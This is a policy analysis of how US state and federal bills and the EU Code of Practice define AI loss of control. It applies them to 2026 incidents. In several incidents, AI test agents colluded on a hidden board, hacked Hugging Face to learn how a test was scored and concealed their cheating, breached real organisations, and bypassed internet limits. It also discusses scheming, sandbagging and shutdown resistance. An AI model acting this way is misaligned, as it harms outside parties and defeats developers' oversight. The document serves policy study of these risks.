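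Most safeguards against misuse are designed to stop dangerous customers. Developers train a model to refuse requests for help with a nerve agent, add filters that block such requests before they reach the model, and check the identity of customers who want access to sensitive abilities. These measures do little when the model itself is the danger. Refusals protect people only if the model cooperates. If the model misbehaves while writing code for its own developer, there are no customer messages to filter and no customer to check.

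Some protections work against both human attackers and rogue models. A limit on how much data can leave a company's servers makes it harder for thieves to steal a model or for the model to copy itself out. Software that monitors an AI agent's actions can catch an attacker's agent as well as a rogue one. But the monitoring has to cover the company's own use of the model as well as its customers', and it has to work even if the model knows about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that penalising a model for trying to evade oversight can teach it to hide its attempts.

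OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also lists safeguards against malicious users separately from safeguards against a misaligned model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, reports that safeguards at the "High" capability level must "sufficiently minimize" either risk, and objects that this standard has no real content. The complaint is fair, and SB 53 doesn't set a stricter one, because each large developer decides for itself what would be enough.

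Another protection is to give AI systems less power. Stix and colleagues recommend restricting where people use AI systems, what tools the systems have and what they may do without approval. In the water company example, a rule that a person must approve any large change in the dose could have prevented the deaths, whether the agent was misaligned or just badly programmed. But the water company would have had to make that rule, and SB 53 imposes duties only on developers.

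### Do rules on misuse cover rogue AI anyway?

Defenders of the weapons-based definitions can argue that these already cover the most likely ways a rogue AI system would hurt people. It might break into a power company, steal money to pay for servers, or persuade someone to make a pathogen. A company that tests whether its model could help a terrorist do these things also learns whether the model could do them alone, so a separate test for rogue AI is less urgent.

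The argument that guarding against misuse also guards against loss of control is strongest for hacking. A model would need to break into other people's computers and stay there to keep running after its developer tried to shut it down. Tests for hacking skills would therefore reveal the risk of escape as well as the risk of criminal use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends continuous monitoring of models with advanced hacking skills, such as Claude Mythos, in case they could power fully autonomous cyber agents. The Consensus also notes that humans might deliberately release a highly autonomous system. Rules that keep dangerous models away from malicious people would directly help prevent this.

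The argument is weaker for biology, because a test of how much a model helps novices doesn't measure what the model could achieve by hiring experts or directing a laboratory.

Tests for weapons abilities miss dangerous abilities that have no use as weapons. The international review lists recognising a test and evading monitoring among the abilities a model would need to cause loss of control, and a weapons test would reveal neither. Capability tests also don't measure propensity, meaning how likely a model is to use an ability against its developer's wishes. A company assessing misuse can assume that some people will want to do harm and concentrate on what the model lets them do. For loss of control, the model's own tendencies matter as much as its abilities, and a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave well only during the test.

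Defenders can also say that narrow definitions are easier to enforce. Stix and colleagues, who want laws to deal with loss of control, worry that vague definitions will lead people to "cry wolf" over minor faults and make the danger seem speculative. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53's limits, though it mostly discusses which companies a law covers. It warns that compliance would become harder if five or ten more states wrote their own definitions of a frontier model.

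This is a good argument for keeping fines and bans narrow, but it doesn't explain why SB 53's reporting rules require an injury. "The model copied its weights to a machine outside the company without permission" is a narrow condition that an engineer could check from server records in an afternoon. It would be much easier to apply than "foreseeable and material", which requires a forecast. The reporting rules in SB 1047 and New York's original bill had no injury requirement.

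The last, political part of the defence is that a modest law gets officials used to receiving reports and companies used to writing them, and legislators can add to it later. The explainer on SB 53 calls the law "a pretty great step" and expresses hope that future laws will build on it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also regards it as a first step, but argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that transparency alone isn't enough. If Congress adopted SB 53's terms for the whole country and stopped states from going further, stronger laws might never follow.

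A narrow reporting rule also makes the definitions harder to extend, because legislators are most likely to widen a definition after a warning. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised yearly summary of critical safety incidents. The summary won't normally include an escape that hurt nobody and involved no deception. In 2026 companies voluntarily disclosed several serious breaches by their own AI agents, but a state that wants early warnings shouldn't have to depend on voluntary disclosure.

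The defence therefore works for sudden attacks in which a rogue system uses familiar methods, especially hacking. It doesn't justify ignoring conduct that might come before such an attack, and it hardly applies to gradual loss of control.

### A Senate bill that names scheming

On September 29, 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill with a much broader definition. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would set up a Department of Energy programme to test advanced AI systems for "adverse AI incidents". Loss of control comes first on the list of these incidents, which also includes weaponisation by an adversary and threats to critical infrastructure.

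The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" by seven kinds of behaviour by an AI system. The first six are acting contrary to its instructions, breaking its operators' rules, changing its safety limits without permission, going beyond its intended scope, pursuing goals of its own, and subverting oversight or shutdown. The seventh is other unpredictable behaviour that is "harmful to humanity". The first six do not require any harm, so a model that copied itself to a rented machine against its operators' rules would count even if engineers deleted the copy immediately.

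The Senate bill treats "scheming behavior" as a separate kind of incident, in which an AI system deceives or tries to deceive its designers or operators. One of the bill's examples is a system hiding its true capabilities, which would cover a model that deliberately did badly on a test. Unlike SB 53, the Senate bill doesn't require the deception to increase catastrophic risk, and it doesn't exclude deception during tests designed to provoke it.

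The bill also mentions outcomes that state legislators avoided. The Department would help Congress determine whether AI systems could "pose existential threats to humanity" or reach superintelligence, and would propose responses, possibly including nationalisation. The bill's list of adverse incidents includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", which is about as close as any of these texts comes to gradual loss of control. MIRI, a research institute that has warned about superintelligence for years, praised the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* for targeting the failures most likely to end in civilisational catastrophe.

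The definition is weak because it covers almost everything. A customer service chatbot deviates from its operator's rules if it swears after being told not to, or gives a refund the rules don't allow. Stix and colleagues would call these deviations at most. Under the bill, the Department would collect data on how likely such incidents are, but the likelihood of breaking some rule would be close to 100% for every model, so testers would have to decide for themselves which failures mattered.

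A broad definition is less harmful in this bill than it would be in SB 1047, because no model has to pass the tests. A developer that cooperated could release a model even if it had schemed in every test. Developers would have to take part in the programme and hand over their code, training data and model weights if the Department asked, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without doing so. Congress would receive a recommendation for permanent rules within 360 days, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

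In a statement quoted by FedScoop, Hawley said the bill would guarantee "common-sense testing and oversight" so that Congress and the public would know more about the risks. WTFVote's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), lists no action since the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it.

### Europe's four risks

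The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, treats loss of control as a separate danger. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to providers of the most advanced models, and the chapter's chairs expected it to cover only about 5 to 15 companies. According to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, these companies must always assess four risks: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

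The Code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists deception, self-replication and resistance to changed goals as possible causes. The definition doesn't require a crime or a minimum number of deaths, and it would cover a model that openly ignored a shutdown command. But a risk counts as systemic only if it has a significant impact on the EU market, so not every small fault qualifies.

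The Code also deals with some of the other problems in SB 53. Under the Code, risks that are difficult or impossible to reverse deserve particular attention, as do risks that could set off others. Like SB 53, it compares models with people, using "lawlessness" to mean acting without reasonable regard for legal duties that would bind a person in the model's position. But it lists lawlessness as one of several tendencies a company should consider, so nobody has to match the model's conduct to a particular crime. Its definition of insider threats includes AI models as well as disgruntled employees, so a company's security has to protect the weights from the model itself.

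| | SB 53 | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A model "evading the control" of its developer or user | Seven kinds of behaviour, plus "scheming" | Humans can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Harm required | Foreseeable risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | None for six of the seven kinds | No figure, but significant impact on the EU market |
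| Gradual loss of control | Not covered | Partly, through civil liberties, competition and jobs | Partly, through risks to "society as a whole" |
| Before release | Publish risk assessments and follow the company's own framework | Take part in federal testing, with no pass mark | Reduce each risk until it is acceptable under the company's own criteria |

The Code has a broader definition than SB 53 and imposes heavier duties. A company must keep reducing a risk until it is acceptable, which could delay a release. This is evidence against the idea that legislators can name loss of control only in laws that impose light duties. But each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, and the Code doesn't set a level of shutdown resistance or deception at which a model must stay off the market. Researchers can't yet say where that level should be, whereas a company making the same judgement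 about pathogens can get help from biologists who have studied them for decades.

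## Do the definitions cover the AI agent breaches of 2026, and what has Congress proposed since?

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force at the time. The agents almost certainly evaded their developer's control, which is one of the acts SB 53 lists, but the law may not have required OpenAI to report it. Members of Congress have since proposed several bills that deal with loss of control more directly, but Congress had passed none of them by the start of December.

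### What the agents did

The agents breached Hugging Face during a hacking test. OpenAI said the breach "occurred during an internal evaluation which prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), which cited Roll Call. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face. The test used an unreleased model.

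METR published its investigation of the breach on August 26. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack mainly served to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and it made this public on July 21. The damage was far below the level the bills call catastrophic. In early November, the law firm Baker Botts noted in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that none of the incidents recently disclosed by leading AI companies had caused over $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

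On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. On September 20, an OpenAI agent got past limits on its internet access during training and consulted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

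### Was the breach a catastrophic risk under SB 53?

The table applies SB 53's conditions to the Hugging Face breach.

| Condition | Does the breach meet it? |
|---|---|
| The risk comes from a developer building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model | Almost certainly, because the law covers a company's internal use of an unreleased model |
| The model commits a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evades control | Probably both |
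| The developer's activity materially contributes to the harm | Yes, since OpenAI ran the agents that attacked |
| The harm arises from a single incident | Probably, since it was one attack on one company over three days |
| There is a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage | Uncertain |

OpenAI could argue that its staff supervised the agents, because they designed and ran the test. This would be hard to maintain, since the company took a week after the attack to work out that its own agents were responsible. It could also argue that the agents had not evaded anyone's control, because it had told them to hack. But permission to attack targets in a test doesn't extend to a real company.

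The threshold is much harder to assess. The state could argue that agents able to break into Hugging Face could also break into a hospital. It could add that many companies download models from Hugging Face, so an intruder who altered those files might do damage far beyond one firm. OpenAI could cite METR's finding that the agents were trying to learn how a test was scored, and argue that they had no obvious reason to go on to a hospital. It could also argue that a risk that depends on a different target and aim may not be "material".

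Foreseeability also depends on when the incident happens. Before July 2026, a developer could have claimed with some justification that it didn't expect hundreds of isolated agents to organise an attack on an outside company, but that claim would be hard for any developer to make about its next test.

### Did OpenAI have to report it?

Developers have to report only critical safety incidents to California, and neither loss of control nor unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as one unless it injures or kills someone. A break-in at a software company is very unlikely to have done that, so California probably couldn't use either item to require a report.

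Another item covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, but it would apply only if the breach met the uncertain condition in the table. Even then, OpenAI could argue that the harm itself had to exceed the threshold, while the state could argue that any harm from such a risk was enough.

The state has a better case on the remaining ground, deception. The agents used an unauthorised message board, and the Breakthrough Journal essay, although sceptical of rogue AI, reported that they covered up their cheating. Hiding misconduct from a developer fairly clearly subverts its monitoring. SB 53 exempts deception during a test designed to elicit it, but OpenAI designed this test to elicit hacking. The state would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Secret cooperation among hundreds of agents in an attack on a real company is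 good evidence of that, though OpenAI would be the first to judge it.

A cautious lawyer would probably have advised OpenAI to report to California. But the duty to report would depend on whether the agents had hidden something from OpenAI, and the attack on Hugging Face would matter only as evidence. If the agents had broken into Hugging Face without concealing anything, OpenAI would have had a strong argument that it didn't have to report.

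SB 1047's broader list of incidents would have fit the case better. The state would not have needed to prove deception, though OpenAI could still have disputed that the breach increased the risk of a critical harm.

Anthropic's breaches raise a different problem, because a model that a misconfigured test directs to a real organisation may attack it while following its instructions exactly. The model would not have evaded anyone's control or deceived anyone, although it may have carried out a cyberattack without meaningful supervision. The OpenAI agent that consulted an outside chatbot got past its developer's limits but caused no apparent harm. SB 53 would require a report of that only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in a way that demonstrated greater catastrophic risk.

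Incident reports are confidential, so a company could have reported any of these breaches, and the state could have followed up, without the public knowing. The state's first anonymised summary, due in 2027, may give some indication of whether this happened.

### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft they had released on June 4. Hendrix (2026) reported in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that lawyers at DLA Piper thought the draft's frontier provisions drew on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The bill's text is dated July 22, a day after the disclosure, so the breach can have had little influence on its wording.

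The Act keeps California's thresholds and most of its definition of catastrophic risk, but changes the weapons clause. It replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available", however basic. A simple correction that got a novice past a failed step could therefore count, if the novice couldn't have found it elsewhere. The new wording is closer than SB 53's to the idea of uplift.

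The Act also adds cyber weapons to the list, so it could cover a case that SB 53 leaves out, in which a gang supervises a model's attack on a power company. The Act would apply only if the model gave non-public help in developing or releasing a cyber weapon and the other conditions were met. It doesn't define "cyber weapon". Malware such as NotPetya would surely qualify, but advice on moving through a company's network might not.

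#### Reporting without harm

The Act makes a greater change to the list of critical safety incidents. It keeps SB 53's four kinds but drops the requirement of death or injury for two of them, unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, notes that three of the four kinds now require no harm. A developer would have to report an incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one had occurred.

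The item on loss of control reads only "Loss of control of such model", and the Act doesn't define the phrase. In ordinary English, it covers the Hugging Face breach. Under the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it would not, because OpenAI was able to contain its agents. Read very broadly, the phrase could even cover a chatbot that ignores an instruction about tone. Depending on how broadly a developer read it, the developer might send the Under Secretary many trivial reports or none at all.

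The Under Secretary may not have the power to decide what counts as loss of control. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office calls the Under Secretary's rulemaking power "narrow". The Act lets the Under Secretary set the format and procedure for reports, but doesn't expressly provide for a definition of loss of control. It would be safer to define the term in the Act itself, for instance to cover any action by a model outside the systems its developer had authorised it to use.

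#### Halting a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could take effect without notice in an emergency and would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making new findings. Anyone who broke an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if they did so wilfully.

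The definition includes evasion of control, which could therefore be a ground for an order, whereas earlier American legislators named it mostly in laws with light duties. The threshold still applies. OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face breach if it counted as loss of control, but the Secretary could have halted the model only after finding an imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage.

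The word "imminent" may restrict the Secretary less than it seems. The Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, so the Secretary could argue that only the chance has to exist now, even if the disaster might be months away. A court might reject this reading, because it would make almost every risk a company lists in its safety framework imminent.

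Supporters of the bill have assumed the narrower meaning. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent testing of AI, welcomed the Act but asked for more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The Act has one intermediate measure for the largest developers. After an incident, the Under Secretary could require a licensed outside body to assess the company again and recommend changes. The company would have to explain its response, but the Act doesn't expressly require it to adopt them.

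An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them, so it wouldn't stop a copy that had escaped to a stranger's server. SB 1047's shutdown duty had the same limit.

In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the Act's sponsors, sought to add language on containing models because of the breach, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). A containment rule would require keeping a model inside its test, and would apply before there was anything to report.

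### A kill switch with an exception for tests

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act revives the shutdown duty from SB 1047. According to Broadband Breakfast, companies would have to keep the ability to stop their systems, report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and obey an order to slow a system or shut it down. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

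The bill might not cover the breach that its sponsors were responding to. A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face attack began inside a test. The government could reasonably argue that the attack still counts because it took place on another company's computers, which were not part of any test, but the bill's wording leaves this uncertain.

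The second obstacle, which is harder to dispute, is the bill's limit on which systems it covers. A system must have cost more than $100 million in computing to train, be offered to others, and have earned its company at least $500 million in the previous year. OpenAI had not released the model in the July test, so the model had no customers. The bill would therefore not cover a model that escaped before its release, even one newer and more capable than the products it does cover.

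The exception for testing has a sensible purpose, because a company that had to report every bad result from red-teaming would have a reason to do less of it. SB 53 addresses this worry more precisely by excluding only deception that a test was designed to elicit. Lieu and Moran could similarly exclude only behaviour whose effects stay inside the test.

Lieu told Bloomberg Government on November 9 that the bill was "a common sense idea" that Congress could pass before the end of the year. At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee.

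Other proposals would let people sue, whether or not the harm counts as a catastrophe. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two such bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act from Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy and Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking. A company in Hugging Face's position would care more about such a law than about a threshold of 50 casualties, because it could recover its losses.

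### Anthropic's draft

In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the familiar thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

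This list is shorter than California's. It omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with murder, extortion and theft by an unsupervised model, but keeps biological weapons and evasion of control. In 2023 Amodei advised senators to start with biological weapons and leave the more abstract danger of losing control until later. His company's 2026 draft gives the two dangers equal status.

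The draft would make it harder to halt a model than the FRONTIER Act would. The Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and no other part of the government could suspend a model. The FRONTIER Act also makes its own procedure the only way to halt a model on these grounds, even for the president, but leaves the first decision to the Secretary. Anthropic had a direct interest in the draft's rule because the federal government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to CNA.

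Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The Hugging Face breach would probably have involved two of the three causes listed in the proposal, a cyberattack and evasion of control. But it would not have met the definition unless a judge accepted that it posed an imminent risk of a much larger disaster. Baker Botts described the proposal as an early, private draft that would also require companies to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department.

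### Senate talks without a text

Three senators tried to write a bill during the autumn: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce it as early as the following week.

Press accounts of the draft describe a stronger duty than anything in SB 53. AI developers would owe a "duty of care", meaning they would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relied on Reuters reporting, the government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic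 Risks* (2026) added that the Secretary of Commerce might be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps.

The scope of a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks depends on what "catastrophic" means, and the senators had published no text. The best evidence was a post on X in which Cruz said he was working with the others on risks involving biological or nuclear threats, as Stan reported. If the bill followed that description, it would be closer to Romney's 2024 list than to the FRONTIER Act, and it would not cover the summer's breaches. But a single post is weak evidence, and Cruz may have picked the examples that would worry Republican voters most.

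By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz said "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill", and he and Klobuchar expected no committee action before the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). After the election, Cruz told reporters he hoped Republicans and Democrats could find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

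### Trahan's revision and the new Congress

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and Trahan began to rework the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relayed a Politico report that her version would widen incident reporting and add rules on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Developers would have to disclose such work and submit it to audits. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

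Recursive self-improvement fits poorly into the older definitions because it need not involve a weapon, a crime or disobedience. A company might ask its model to design a successor, and the model might comply. The danger is that people would understand each new model less well than the last, and would have fewer chances to notice a fault before the next model inherited it. SB 1047 touched on this only in its testing rules. Trahan's rules, as Politico described them, would address the practice directly, without requiring a forecast of casualties.

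Rep. Trahan's revision would also change how the bill treats state laws. The July text would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and her office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. The revision, which she outlined on November 19, would override only weaker state laws, creating what she called "a federal floor". Illinois could then widen its definition of an incident, which the July text would probably prevent. Trahan had not published the revised text by late November.

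Several Democrats and one independent went further than either version. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to oversee it. Crowell & Moring notes that the bill defines superintelligence partly by abilities such as speeding up AI research, entering secured systems without permission and continuing to run when a human tries to shut it down. Like Executive Order 14110, the bill bases its definition on capability and doesn't require a minimum number of victims. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had already shown at least one of the listed abilities, entering secured systems without permission.

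The table shows how far each proposal had got by December 1, 2026.

| Proposal | Form | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Introduced bill | Reportable without harm; can justify a halt if a catastrophe is imminent |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | Introduced bill | Companies must be able to shut systems down; excludes incidents during structured testing |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September) | Introduced bill | Continuing to run despite a shutdown attempt is part of the definition |
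| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Press reports of a draft | Unknown; Cruz mentioned biological and nuclear threats |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | Press reports of a private draft | One of three causes that can justify a halt |
| Trahan's revision (November) | Outline and press reports | Wider incident reports; audits of recursive self-improvement |
| Senator Maria Cantwell's framework | Outline | Developers would report loss of control over autonomous agents |
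| Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act | Press reports of a planned bill | Bans models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards exist |

### Do sponsors now speak openly of rogue AI?

In August 2024 Wiener assured Lofgren that "Terminator" risks were not the focus of his bill. Some members of Congress now take nearly the opposite approach. When the FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, argued for it by citing a recent incident in which, she said, an advanced AI system "broke out of its own developer's testing environment". Her statement appears in a release from Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), in which Subramanyam called the situation "a four-alarm fire".

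The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, is milder than its name suggests. It would direct NIST to write standards, with several layers of security, for organisations that use AI agents. In 2024 a sponsor might have called the same bill a cybersecurity measure.

The groups behind the earlier bills have changed their language too. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), a coalition wrote that advanced AI presents "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security Project Action, which had both backed SB 1047. At the time, the bill's supporters were telling critics that nobody needed to believe in extinction to support it. The coalition cited "AI models escaping human oversight and even committing cybersecurity crimes"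 and asked for binding standards set by the government.

The breach made this easier to say because it was an actual case of loss of control, with a date and a victim. Before July 2026, a politician describing an AI system escaping its developer had to rely on laboratory tests or films. Houchin could cite an incident that a company had admitted two days earlier. She also did not have to claim that the agents had hated anyone or wanted power, and METR's finding about the scoring suggests a more mundane explanation.

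Not every sponsor has followed. Obernolte and Trahan spoke only of "catastrophic risk", their bill's neutral term, in the release that quoted Houchin. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) paraphrases Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, as counting both cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue unintended objectives among his priorities. Cruz, whose agreement a bipartisan Senate bill may still need, has mentioned biological and nuclear threats.

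San Francisco voters elected Wiener to the House in November, so he will be able to take part in the debate. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, his agenda calls for federal safety requirements against catastrophic risk, with independent checks and fines, which makes it more like SB 1047 than SB 53.
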